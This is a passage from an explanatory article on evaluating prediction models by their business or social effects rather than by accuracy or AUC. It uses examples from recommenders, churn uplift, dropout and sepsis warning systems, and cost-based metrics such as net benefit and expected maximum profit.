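Bernardi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of saturation at Booking.com. In segment saturation, the old and new models give the same output so often that few users see anything different. In value saturation, no model, however good, could add much value. In the table, even a perfect model would add only two bookings to the old model's 28, because most people who book would do so whatever the site suggested.

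Saturation can take a long time. Bernardi and colleagues also chart experiments on one recommendation product, in which each new version brought a statistically significant gain over the first. Motohashi remarks that the gains seem to be levelling off. The chart shows only significant gains, so it may leave out versions that failed. Some of the gains came from redefining the prediction problem, which Bernardi and colleagues consider a very effective way to find more value. For example, a team can learn what users like from their reviews instead of their clicks.

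### High risk does not mean that help will work

Subscription companies often predict which customers are about to leave (churn) and send an offer to those at highest risk. The offer is worth sending only if it changes what the customer does. The change an action causes is called its uplift. Here, it is how much the offer lowers the customer's probability of leaving.

Suppose a company has 1,000 customers and can afford 200 offers.

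| Customers | Number | Leave without offer | Leave with offer | Kept per 100 offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determined to leave | 200 | 80% | 78% | 2 |
| Undecided | 200 | 40% | 25% | 15 |
| Forgot they subscribe | 100 | 20% | 30% | −10 |
| Loyal | 500 | 5% | 5% | 0 |

If a model predicts churn accurately for each group, the company sends all 200 offers to the customers who are determined to leave and keeps 4 of them. It would keep 30 customers if it sent the offers to the undecided ones instead. With a cruder model that can't distinguish the two groups, it would send about 100 offers to each and keep 17 customers. Improving the churn model raises its AUC, but the company keeps 13 fewer customers.

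*Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) uses two field experiments to compare targeting the customers most likely to leave with targeting those most likely to respond to an offer. A membership organisation in North America added a gift to some of its renewal letters, and a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up their accounts. Ascarza used the results to model which kinds of customer responded. According to the prize committee quoted in the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility*, targeting the customers most likely to respond, instead of those most likely to leave, lowered churn by between 4.1 and 8.7 percentage points. Targeting those most likely to leave sometimes raised churn.

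An offer can drive customers away by making them think about a contract they had stopped noticing. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* describes an experiment in which a company advised some customers to switch to the plan that would cost them least. Over the next three months, 10% of these customers left, compared with 6% of those who got no advice. The results supported two explanations: the advice made customers less reluctant to switch, and it made likely leavers pay more attention to how much they used the service.

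Customers also differ in how much money the company makes by keeping them. Marketing researcher Aurélie Lemmens, quoted by the Rotterdam School of Management, criticises the usual methods for ignoring this and proposes choosing customers by the extra profit an offer brings. If undecided customers spent very little, even a 15-point uplift might not pay for the offers.

Uplift is harder to predict than risk because nobody can observe the same customer both with and without the offer. A churn model can learn from records of who left, but an uplift model needs an experiment. The company sends the offer to a random part of a pilot group, compares similar customers who did and did not get it, and applies what it learned to everyone else. One pilot may not be enough, because customers' observable characteristics can predict their responses poorly. Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer (2026) combined repeated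 marketing experiments and found that about 80% of the gains came from customers' underlying responsiveness, not from observable characteristics.

A good risk model can therefore still beat a poor uplift model. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) found that giving help to the people at highest risk tends to do more good than giving it at random. Targeting by uplift did substantially more good, but only in simulations with better uplift estimates than are now available. In those simulations, uplift was the better guide unless policymakers cared very strongly about helping high-risk people whether or not they would benefit.

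### The model predicts the wrong thing

A model can also predict a proxy more accurately without improving the outcome. Travel sites may train a recommender to predict clicks because they can record clicks within seconds, while bookings are rarer. Bernardi and colleagues list over-optimisation of such a proxy as another reason why better models brought no more business. Suppose a model gets 100 clicks from 1,000 visitors, and 5% of the clicks lead to a booking, giving 5 bookings. A second model predicts clicks better and gets 130, but only 3.5% lead to a booking because many of the extra clicks come from idle curiosity, so the site gets 4.55 bookings.

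A team can make a proxy useless by trying to raise it directly. Spotify's *When Proxy Metrics Break* describes product changes that raised a proxy, such as the number of likes, by 20% while the long-term metric barely moved. The article describes general experience and gives no data from a named experiment. Likes are informative as long as people give them only because they enjoy the music. If the team redesigns the app to encourage likes, people give more of them without enjoying the music more. At the German retailer OTTO, by contrast, favouring clicks brought more sales overall. Clicks can be a good target, but a company has to check whether more clicks lead to the outcome it wants.

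Bernardi and colleagues also suggest that some users dislike predictions that are too good, an effect they call the "uncanny valley". Their example is a system that recommended destinations using a Markov chain, a simple model that predicts the next step from the current one. Travellers may be unsettled when a website seems to know where they want to go. Motohashi's slides put a question mark after both the uncanny valley and the over-optimised proxy, which seems right, since Booking.com's 23 comparisons are too few to tell which of the four explanations is the main one.

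An accurate prediction can be useless because it doesn't change what the user does. If a traveller has already decided on Rome, recommending Rome is correct and will probably get a click, but it doesn't bring the site another booking.

### People have to act on the prediction

In many organisations, the model only produces a warning, and a person decides what to do about it. From 2012 to 2023, the US state of Wisconsin ran the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which estimated each middle school student's chance of graduating from high school on time and labelled the student as low, moderate or high risk. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied about 215,000 students with eighth-grade scores and later graduation records.

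The scores ranked students fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of students labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate-risk and under 70% of those labeled high-risk. But the system was meant to raise graduation rates, and a good ranking can't show whether it did. If the warnings worked, students labeled high-risk should have graduated more often than they would have without the label.

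Perdomo and colleagues tested this with a regression discontinuity design, which treats the cutoff between two labels as a natural experiment. For most students, a score below about 0.755 led to a high-risk label and a score just above it led to a moderate-risk label. Students with scores of 0.754 and 0.756 were nearly identical, so if those just below the cutoff graduated noticeably more often, the label would be the likely reason.

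| Change of label | Students near the cutoff | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 |

A 4.8-point increase would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the interval includes zero, so the labels may have had no effect. By the usual rule of thumb, a study would need about four times as many students near the cutoff to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of this size.

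The design also measures the label's effect only on students near the cutoff, not on those with the lowest scores, who may need different help. It misses any benefit shared by students on both sides of the cutoff, such as a school checking on all its students because of DEWS. The result is therefore weak evidence about the system as a whole, although it is the best available on its long-term effect. In an earlier randomised trial of warning systems in 73 schools in three Midwestern states, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, but there was no effect on suspensions or low grades.

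Schools may not have known what to do with the warnings. The state education department offered training and recommended starting with high-risk students, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that schools got no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what help students received. Without those records, nobody can tell whether the help was ineffective or never reached students.

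Perdomo and colleagues think that identifying students at risk of dropping out is not the main obstacle to helping them. Five schools account for 10% of all dropouts in Wisconsin, and adding a student's own grades and absences to data on their school and district improves predictions of dropout only slightly. They argue that the state could target help just as effectively by school, without predicting each student's risk. This assumes that help works equally well for every student who is not already very likely to graduate. If it works mainly for a particular kind of student, individual data could still be useful. They also warn against applying the result to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

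*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* mentions a hospital study in which an automated warning score failed to reduce deaths or transfers to intensive care because it produced too many alerts. The paper's own trial used an AI model that catches as many emergencies with fewer alerts per patient, and found fewer cardiac arrests and deaths. The more accurate model may have helped because staff had fewer false alarms to deal with. But the trial did not assign patients at random, so other differences between the groups may explain the result.

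Several systems warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. In a study of five hospitals that *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites, patients whose doctors confirmed the alert within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than other patients with an alert. Some of that difference may be due to doctors responding fastest to patients who were easier to diagnose or treat. Randomised trials give stronger evidence. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* summarises two:

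| | Alert with automatic message to a pharmacist | Machine learning alert in a Thai hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 598 | 574 |
| Median time to antibiotics without alert | 3.0 hours | 50 minutes |
| Median time to antibiotics with alert | 2.3 hours | 46 minutes |

The Thai model had an AUC of 0.93 but saved only four minutes, probably in part because the hospital was already quick. The alert that also went to a pharmacist saved about 40 minutes, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks (a median of 24.1 instead of 22.5). *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026), a letter to a medical journal, argues that hospitals should judge sepsis alerts by whether they change care safely, not by their AUC. It also cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which patients in emergency departments with such alerts had a 19% lower risk of death.

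### Better predictions or more capacity?

An organisation that helps people at risk can spend money on better predictions or on helping more people. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares the two options using records of about 275,000 German jobseekers. The model predicted how long each person would stay unemployed and explained 15% of the variation in that length, which is typical for predictions of this kind. About 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year.

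The table applies their results to an employment office with 100,000 new jobseekers, of whom 15,000 will be out of work for more than a year.

| Who gets attention from a caseworker | Long-term unemployed people found |
|---|---|
| 10,000 people chosen at random | 1,500 |
| 10,000 people chosen by the model | 4,200 |
| 25,000 people chosen by the model | 8,400 |
| 40,000 people chosen by the model | about 11,250 |
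| 10,000 people chosen by a perfect model | 10,000 |

The existing model finds nearly three times as many at-risk jobseekers as random selection. Nobody knows how to build a perfect model, so the realistic choice is between a slightly better one and more caseworkers. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compared the benefit of explaining another 10 percentage points of the variation in outcomes with that of seeing another 10% of jobseekers. With the existing model, seeing more jobseekers identified more people at risk than better prediction did, across a wide range of office sizes. Better prediction was worth more if the office started with no useful model, or if it had a nearly perfect model and almost enough capacity for everyone at risk.

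A decision tree with only four levels of questions, which fits on a single sheet of paper, found between 1% and 8% fewer of the people at risk than the complex model, depending on how many jobseekers the office could see. For the office that sees 10,000 people, even an 8% loss would mean missing about 340 more people at risk. Judging from the table, the office could make up for this by seeing roughly 1,200 more jobseekers.

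Ten points of explained variation and ten points of capacity are not equivalent, so comparing them requires knowing what each costs. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues divide the gain from capacity by the gain from prediction, and advise expanding capacity if that ratio exceeds the ratio of their costs. If extra capacity finds three times as many people as better prediction would but costs four times as much, the office should improve its predictions. They count only how many people the office finds, not whether the help works.

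Whether a more accurate model is worth paying for can depend on how one measures benefit. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, simulated a programme in Ethiopia that gives poor households 100 dollars each. The planner can pay 13 dollars to survey a household, to better judge whether it is poor, or spend the money on more grants. If the goal is to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, an extra grant does much more good than an extra survey but costs about eight times as much. In the simulation, a typical programme that had surveyed 20% of households and gave grants to 5% had the balance about right. If a dollar instead counts for more the poorer the household is, the same programme should spend less on grants and more on surveys, because it now matters which poor households it reaches.

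Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues also cite a study of eviction prevention in which outreach to individually selected households did much better than outreach by neighbourhood. This result contrasts with the argument for targeting whole schools in Wisconsin. Individual predictions are probably more useful where people at risk live among people who are not at risk.

Better predictions can also take time, and an organisation that waits for them may be too late to help some people. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show that more observations make predictions for individuals more accurate, but may not improve the ranking of people by need. Where inequality is high, this can be a reason to help early with less accurate predictions.

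### Running costs and volume

A more accurate model often needs more computation, which can slow down a website. Booking.com measured the harm by adding artificial delays. Increasing latency, the time users wait for a response, by about 30% reduced conversions (visits that end in a booking) by about 0.5%. A new model that would otherwise raise conversions by 0.5% therefore brings no gain if it also increases latency by 30%.

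An ordinary live test measures the combined effect of better predictions and longer waits. To separate them, Bernardi and colleagues recommend a test with three groups. The site runs the model and uses its predictions for the first group, runs the model but ignores its predictions for the second, and does not run the model for the third. The difference between the first two groups measures the value of the predictions, and the difference between the last two measures the effect of the delay.

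If a model predicts well but responds too slowly, engineers can try to speed it up. Booking.com prefers models with few parameters, calculates some predictions in advance and stores the answers to frequent requests. The newspaper Ekstra Bladet had to choose between a slow neural network that got slightly more clicks and a much faster model.

Volume can make even a tiny improvement valuable. Suppose a new model catches one more fraud in every 10,000 payments, which raises B strict's sensitivity from 65% to 66%. At 1,000 euros per fraud, a company that handles 10,000 payments a month saves 12,000 euros a year, which would cover an engineer's salary for only a short time. A company that handles a billion payments a year saves 100 million euros. Building the model costs both companies about the same, although the larger one pays more to run it.

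In OTTO's live test, a 1% better offline score went with about 0.76% more units sold. If the same relationship held for a shop that sells a billion euros' worth of goods a year through its recommendations, a 1% better score would bring in about 7.6 million euros in extra sales. Yet a 1% gain would be easy to dismiss in a research paper, and a live test on a small site could not detect its effect on sales.

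### Predictions that change the outcome

Acting on a prediction may change the outcome it predicted. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) gives the example of a prosecutor's office that uses scores to decide which cases to prioritise. Investigators then interview more witnesses and analyse more evidence in high-scoring cases, which changes how strong those cases are. Researchers call this performative prediction, a term from a 2020 paper by Perdomo and others.

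A model's measured accuracy can fall because its predictions were used to help people. Suppose a school flags 100 students who each have a 30% risk of dropping out. Without help, 30 would leave. The school helps all of them, and only 18 leave. The model's measured precision is then 18%, and its predictions of 30% look much too high. If the help had been useless, precision would have been 30% and the predictions would have looked perfectly calibrated.

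The school can make things worse by retraining the model on these records. The new model predicts an 18% risk for such students. If the school helps only students with a risk above 25%, it stops helping them, and 30% drop out again. The next model flags them once more, and the cycle repeats. The 2020 paper calls a prediction performatively stable if it matches the outcomes that follow when people act on it. In this example, no prediction is stable with a threshold of 25%. With a threshold of 15%, a prediction of 18% is stable, because the school keeps helping and 18% keep leaving.

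Something like this could have happened in Wisconsin, where the department retrained DEWS every year. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 learned from students who were in eighth grade from 2011–12 to 2015–16, and schools had DEWS scores for the last three of those five years. DEWS also underestimated students' chances of graduating. Warnings that worked would have that effect, but the gap is far too large for them to be the main reason. White students with scores of about 0.35 graduated about 80% of the time, whereas the estimated effect of a high-risk label is only 5 percentage points.

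De Unánue and Sobrino conclude that an organisation should judge a model by its effects, compared with what the organisation did before. To measure those effects, it needs some cases in which nobody acts on the prediction. If the payment company ran B strict and blocked flagged payments automatically, it could let a random one in twenty through to see which were fraudulent. That would cost it about 3,250 euros in fraud for every 10,000 payments. A school could do the same only by withholding help from students it believes are at risk, which is much harder to justify.

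## Can a metric be built from the money at stake?

The payment company already built such a metric when it multiplied each option's misses and false alarms by their costs and picked the option with the lowest total. But a total in euros grows with the number of payments in the test file, and calculating it requires the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm, which the company may not know. Researchers in medicine, marketing and lending have turned the total into metrics that avoid one or both problems.

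### Net benefit and decision curves

Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006 to evaluate medical tests and prediction models. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* places it between statistics such as AUC, which say little about clinical value, and full decision analyses, which are too unwieldy for routine use. The method uses net benefit:

$$\text{Net benefit}=\frac{TP}{n}-\frac{FP}{n}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

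Here $n$ is the number of cases and $p_t$ is the lowest risk at which the user would act. For the payment company $p_t$ is the cost ratio, so the last fraction is the price of a false alarm divided by the price of a miss. With phone calls at 20 euros it is 0.02, and B strict gets

$$\frac{65}{10{,}000}-\frac{99}{10{,}000}\times 0.02=0.0063$$

B strict scores 0.0063 and A loose scores 0.0055. Multiplying the unrounded scores by 10,000 payments and 1,000 euros per fraud shows that B strict saves 63,020 euros and A loose saves 55,400 euros compared with flagging nothing. Without reference to money, B strict is worth as much as a model that catches 63 of the 100 frauds and raises no false alarms. Flagging nothing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 0.01, the share of payments that are fraudulent, so the size of the score can be interpreted, unlike the size of an AUC.

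The threshold $p_t$ determines both which cases the user flags and how heavily a false alarm counts, so bad calibration lowers net benefit. *Decision curve analysis*, a paper on confidence intervals for net benefit, describes two models that predict prostate cancer. One has an AUC of 0.67 but is somewhat miscalibrated, and the other has an AUC of 0.61. A doctor can't weigh a better AUC against worse calibration because the two are in different units, but net benefit combines both effects in one number.

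A decision curve shows net benefit at every plausible threshold, next to the results of acting on everybody and on nobody. These are four points from the curves of models A and B, with calibrated scores:

| Price of a false alarm (euros) | Threshold | Model A | Model B | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1% | 0.0040 | **0.0055** | −0.0890 |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.0055 | **0.0063** | −0.0098 |
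| 5 | 0.5% | **0.0085** | 0.0075 | 0.0051 |
| 1 | 0.1% | **0.0093** | 0.0090 | 0.0090 |

A company that doesn't know its price can see that A is better until the price reaches just under 16 euros, and B is better above that. B is useless at the price in the last row, because even its least suspicious grade has a fraud risk of 0.19%, so the company would flag every payment.

The curves come from a sample of 10,000 payments, which is too few to settle the choice. If A loose flags every payment that B strict flags, B's lead at 20 euros is 7,620 euros, with a 95% interval from about −3,200 to 18,500. The interval is wide because the lead depends on only 30 extra frauds. A company that has to choose today should still take B. If it can wait, it can use the interval to decide whether to collect more data first.

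The idea is older than 2006. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces it to Peirce, the logician who responded to Finley's tornado forecasts. Peirce multiplied the number of correct warnings by the profit from each, subtracted the number of false ones multiplied by the loss from each, and divided by the number of forecasts. Dividing again by the profit from a correct warning gives net benefit, which depends only on the ratio of loss to profit. Finley issued 28 correct warnings and 72 false ones, so his warnings were worth having if a correct one did at least 2.6 times as much good as a false one did harm. Doctors can often say how many unnecessary biopsies they would accept to find one cancer, even if they couldn't put a price on either. This weakens the same paper's objection that nobody can measure profit and loss in most medical applications.

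### Expected maximum profit

Marketing researchers started from the profit of a campaign. Verbraken, Verbeke and Baesens (2013), in *A Novel Profit Maximizing Metric for Measuring Classification Performance*, proposed expected maximum profit (EMP) for companies that make offers to customers who seem about to leave. Höppner, Stripling and colleagues (2017), in *Profit Driven Decision Trees for Churn Prediction*, set out the formula, which in simpler notation is

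$$\text{Profit per customer}=\big(\gamma(V-d)-f\big)\,\frac{TP}{n}-(d+f)\,\frac{FP}{n}$$

$V$ is what the company earns by keeping a customer, $d$ the cost of the offer, $f$ the cost of contacting someone, and $\gamma$ the probability that a customer who was about to leave accepts the offer and stays. The recommended values of $V$, $d$ and $f$ for telecom companies are 200, 10 and 1 euros. If $\gamma$ is 0.3, contacting a customer who was about to leave earns 56 euros on average, and contacting a loyal one costs 11. The company should therefore contact everyone whose risk of leaving is above 11/67, or 16%.

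Companies usually know the three amounts fairly well, but not $\gamma$. EMP is therefore a weighted average of the highest profit the model allows at each possible $\gamma$. The recommended weights come from a Beta(6,14) distribution, which has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. At a $\gamma$ of 0.2 the company should contact customers with a risk above 23%, and at 0.4 those above 13%. The calculation also gives the average share of customers to contact, which can't be read from AUC.

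EMP averages the highest profit at each value of $\gamma$, which amounts to letting the company learn $\gamma$ before it decides whom to contact. A company that has to decide first will earn less, so EMP is an upper bound on its expected profit. That company needs only the average of $\gamma$, because profit rises linearly with $\gamma$.

Verbraken, Bravo and colleagues (2014), in *Development and application of consumer credit scoring models using profit-based classification measures*, adapted EMP to lending. Rejecting an applicant who would have defaulted saves the lender whatever part of the loan would have been lost, from none to all of it. Rejecting one who would have repaid loses the lender its return. With a return of 26.44%, the lender should never reject people whose default risk is below 21%, even if every default wiped out the whole loan. AUC includes the part of the ROC curve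 where applicants are that safe, and EMP leaves it out. Verbraken and colleagues drew four ROC curves with the same AUC, 0.65, whose EMP ranged from 0.76% to 1.65% of the amount lent. On loans of 1,000 euros, that is a range of 7.60 to 16.50 euros per applicant.

They then tested EMP on loans that a government organisation had made to very small businesses. They tuned neural networks by accuracy, AUC and EMP, and set a cutoff for each. They also tried logistic regression, a simpler model with nothing to tune. The table gives the total profit in euros on the test loans.

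| Borrowers and model | Accuracy | AUC | EMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, neural network | 718,304 | 719,754 | **764,680** |
| Returning, neural network | 3,751,123 | 3,662,233 | **3,781,266** |
| New, logistic regression | 691,468 | 691,468 | **691,485** |
| Returning, logistic regression | 3,648,778 | 3,528,172 | **3,687,437** |

EMP gave the highest profit every time, between 17 euros and about 159,000 euros more than AUC, or up to 6%. But these gains come mostly from the cutoff rather than the choice of model. AUC doesn't provide a cutoff, so Verbraken and colleagues added a rule based on average costs. With logistic regression, all three metrics led to the same model, and for new borrowers AUC and EMP led to the same neural network. They led to different networks only for returning borrowers, where the cutoffs differed too, so the choice of model accounts for an unknown part of the 119,000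 euro (3%) gain. A lender that ranked models by AUC and then chose its cutoff carefully might have lost very little.

For churn, Höppner and colleagues say the 2013 study found large discrepancies between AUC and EMP, and lower profits when AUC was used to choose the model. They also train decision trees to maximise EMP directly and report significantly higher profits than with ordinary trees, but they calculate those profits with the EMP formula.

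The lending data also show that a model with a higher AUC can have a lower EMP. The best network for returning borrowers had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.68 for the best one for new borrowers, yet EMP was 2.3% of the amount lent for returning borrowers and 3.0% for new ones. About 31% of new borrowers defaulted, compared with 20% of returning ones, so even a mediocre model had more losses to prevent.

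### Weighted accuracy, and costs that differ by case

Lombardo and colleagues keep the familiar form of accuracy and put the prices into it:

$$\text{Weighted accuracy}=\frac{w\,TP+(1-w)\,TN}{w\,(TP+FN)+(1-w)(TN+FP)},\qquad w=\frac{C_{FN}}{C_{FN}+C_{FP}}$$

This metric equals one minus the ratio of the cost of the model's mistakes to the cost of getting every case wrong. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, it is ordinary accuracy. For the company that phones, getting every case wrong would cost 298,000 euros, so B strict scores 1 − 36,980/298,000, or 87.6%, and A loose scores 85.0%. The metric always ranks models in the same order as total cost, but its scores are easy to misread, because a model that flags nothing still scores 66.4%.

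Lombardo and colleagues also show how to adjust the weights when the test file has a different prevalence from real life. In a file with equal numbers of frauds and honest payments, the phoning company should count each fraud about half as much as each honest payment, because balancing the file makes a fraud count 99 times as much as an honest payment and the company's own figure is 50 times. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) deals with the same problem for decision curves in case-control studies, where researchers choose how many sick people to include.

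The calculations so far use 1,000 euros as the cost of every missed fraud, but real frauds differ in size. To find out how much this matters, Lombardo and colleagues simulated churn and credit decisions using real customers' bills and incomes. They generated many sets of predictions and ranked them by weighted accuracy with average costs, then by the true total cost. The two rankings agreed closely at nearly every combination of prevalence and cost ratio. They diverged when roughly 2% of customers or fewer brought in 60% of revenue or more.

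That is only partly reassuring, because the simulated mistakes fell on customers at random. A real fraud model may systematically miss the largest frauds, since the most skilled thieves also steal the most. Suppose 90 of the company's 100 frauds cost 500 euros each and ten cost 5,500, so that the average is still 1,000. B strict misses 35 frauds. Its mistakes cost 19,480 euros if it catches all ten large ones and 69,480 if it misses them all. For A loose, the range is from 42,100 to 67,100. Each model's counts are the same at both ends of its range, so no metric that uses only the counts can show which model costs less.

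A company that has the amounts on record, as a payment company does, can simply add up the money in the frauds that each model missed. For churn, the company has to forecast what each customer will spend. *Profit-based model selection for customer retention using individual customer lifetime values*, by Óskarsdóttir and Baesens, extends the expected maximum profit measure (EMP) to customers of unequal value. *e-Profits* (2025) criticises EMP for using the same parameters for everyone, and finds that the ranking of models changes when each customer has their own parameters.

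Lombardo and colleagues also estimate the losses from choosing by the wrong metric, but their large figures are a poor guide to choices between useful models. Their simulated model has a sensitivity equal to the square of its false positive rate, which is worse than guessing, so the cheapest option is always to flag everything or nothing.

### Where do the prices come from?

In *What Leaders Should Know About Measuring AI Project Value* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Eric Siegel argues that data scientists should report savings to managers instead of precision or recall. In a 2023 survey he cites, data scientists ranked business metrics as most important but said they most often measured technical ones. Siegel blames the software, which mostly calculates technical metrics.

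His example is a bank with 100 million card transactions a year, of which 100,000 are fraudulent. A missed fraud costs 500 dollars, so the bank loses 50 million dollars a year without a model. Wrongly blocking a customer costs 100 dollars. His model saves 16 million dollars, even though it is less accurate (99.8%) than doing nothing (99.9%). For example, a model that catches 65,000 frauds and blocks 165,000 honest transactions would fit these figures.

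A savings curve plots the money saved at each threshold against the share of cases flagged. For the payment company that phones, B's savings peak at 63,020 euros with 164 payments flagged, and A's at 55,400 euros with 2,075 flagged. With either model, the company loses 98,000 euros if it flags every payment. A manager can read the expected savings from the curve, along with the number of phone calls needed to get them.

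Philip Le, a reader of Siegel's article, commented that figures like the 100 and 500 dollars are hard to estimate accurately in practice. Siegel replied that a reasonable estimate is much better than the usual practice of making none. He is right, but the estimate needs a range. With 65,000 catches and 165,000 false alarms, this threshold saves about 24 million dollars if a wrongly blocked customer costs 50 dollars, and nothing if the cost is 197 dollars. The case for the threshold depends on the 100-dollar figure, which represents customers switching to another card and is hard to measure.

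Verbraken and colleagues tested how much wrong inputs matter in lending. Small errors in the estimated return on a loan made little difference, but greatly overestimating it lowered profits because the lender accepted too many bad borrowers. Replacing the observed pattern of losses with a textbook distribution cost about 10% of the profit in one case. That is more than the gain from using EMP instead of AUC in any of the four comparisons, so a lender with a poor estimate of its losses could do worse with EMP than with AUC and a sensible cutoff.

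People who can't say what an error costs can often say which of two outcomes is worse, and Lombardo and colleagues turn such judgements into limits on the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm. Suppose 5% of cases are positive. A manager says that flagging nothing is worse than catching every positive while wrongly flagging 60% of the negatives, so a miss costs at least 11.4 times as much as a false alarm. The manager also says that flagging everything is worse than getting 60% of each class wrong, so a miss costs at most 12.7 times as much.

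That range is suspiciously narrow because of the 60%. With 50% in both questions, the limits are 9.5 and 19. With 70%, which Lombardo and colleagues also consider suitable, the same two answers contradict each other. The method is more trustworthy if the questions are about the options on offer. The payment company only has to ask whether it would bother 1,881 more customers to catch 30 more frauds. A company that refuses to answer but runs A loose instead of B strict is still acting as if a miss were at least as bad as 63 false alarms.

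### Averaging over a plausible range

A company with a range of prices can average the cost over that range and ignore the rest. Flores and colleagues found a quick way to do this for cost ratios spread evenly between $a$ and $b$:

$$\text{Average cost}=\frac{1}{2(b-a)}\Big[\text{mean}\,(y-s')^2-\text{mean}\,(y-y')^2\Big]$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a fraud and 0 for an honest payment, and $s'$ is the model's score, moved to the nearest end of the range if it lies outside. (The outcome $y$ becomes $y'$ in the same way.) With a range from 0.005 to 0.02, scores of 0.9 and 0.4 both become 0.02, because the company would flag both payments at any price it considers possible. A range from 0 to 1 gives half the Brier score. (The published formula again leaves out the 2.)

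| Range of cost ratios | Price of a false alarm (euros) | Average cost, model A | Average cost, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Any | 0.0041 | **0.0037** |
| 0.01 to 0.03 | About 10 to 31 | 0.0042 | **0.0036** |
| 0.005 to 0.02 | About 5 to 20 | **0.0030** | 0.0034 |

Flores and colleagues prefer a uniform distribution to the Beta distributions that Hand uses for the H-measure, because few users know how wide a Beta distribution should be, while most can name prices that are clearly too low and too high. In their breast cancer example, the model with the lowest cost between the guideline thresholds had the worst ordinary Brier score of the four. Moving the ends of the range slightly didn't change which model had the lowest cost, but widening it towards 0 to 1 eventually did.

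When the costs of mistakes are merely unknown, using a range answers the objections to putting a price on them. For example, the company that phones would correctly choose B with a range of 10 to 31 euros, even though A is better at the bottom of that range.

It works less well when people disagree. Suppose the fraud department thinks a false alarm costs 5 euros and customer service thinks it costs 20. The last row of the table covers both views and puts A first, which favors the fraud department and hides the fact that customer service would have chosen B. A decision curve is more useful here because it shows that the choice between A and B depends on whether a false alarm costs more or less than 16 euros. Someone with authority over both departments then has to decide.

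Averaging makes more sense when each person affected can use their own threshold, as patients can. Flores and colleagues explain why they average costs instead of net benefit in such cases. In their prostate cancer example, patients may agree on how bad death is but not on how bad the side effects are. If death counts as 1 and the side effects count as 0.1 for one man and 0.4 for another, treating a cancer does 0.9 of good for the first man and 0.6 for the second. Net benefit counts each as one true positive, so averaging it over patients mixes different units, whereas the average cost keeps death at 1 for everyone.

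As the example also shows, net benefit and the average cost can be used even if some harms can't be put in money, because they need only a rate at which people would trade one harm for another. Some people refuse to name any rate where lives are at stake, and an organisation may instead set a minimum sensitivity. A range of rates doesn't help when costs differ by case, because it describes uncertainty about a single rate that applies to every case. It can't show whether a model misses the expensive frauds.

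Prevalence can be uncertain too. Flores and colleagues, in their paper on clinical priorities, also average over a range of prevalences, because medical models are often trained on data with a far higher proportion of sick people than a clinic sees. For the company that texts, a tenfold fall in fraud was enough to make B the better model.

### What stored data can't price

All these formulas assign the same cost to every false alarm, but the cost can rise as false alarms accumulate. A customer whose card the company blocks for the third time in a month may leave, and clerks with 1,980 extra calls to make will reach the real victims later. The savings are also measured against flagging nothing, which overstates them if the company already has rules that stop some frauds.

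The most serious gap in the EMP formula is that it gives every customer who is about to leave the same chance of being won back. This is false for three groups of customers at the subscription company from the previous section: determined leavers, undecided customers, and customers who had forgotten they were paying. For each group, the table compares the profit from contacting them calculated with the formula, using the recommended values and a $\gamma$ of 0.3, to the profit the company would really make if a kept customer is worth 200 euros.

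| Group contacted | Profit by the formula (euros) | Real profit (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 determined to leave | 8,520 | 160 |
| 200 undecided | 3,160 | 4,300 |
| 100 who forgot they subscribe | 240 | −2,800 |

According to the formula, the company should contact all three groups and expect to make 11,920 euros, but it would make only 1,660. It would make 4,300 euros by contacting only the undecided customers, whom the formula ranks far behind the determined leavers. The prices are right and the churn predictions are perfect, so the error is in $\gamma$. Its true value is 0.025 for determined leavers and 0.375 for undecided customers, and the offer does harm in the forgetful group.

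*Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* replaces the shared $\gamma$ with a prediction of the offer's uplift for each customer, measured in money after subtracting the offer's cost, and ranks customers by that prediction. Assigning more accurate costs to errors can't supply the prediction, because measuring uplift requires an experiment. The study uses two experiments.

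## What happens when a factory's requirements replace the standard metrics?

A factory may not know what a faulty circuit board costs once it leaves the inspection station, because the damage shows up later, in another department or at a customer. It may still be able to set a limit on how many faulty boards it will tolerate. Pfab and Rothering (2025), in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, built metrics from such limits and compared them with the standard ones on data from a Siemens production line.

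### The filter and its two targets

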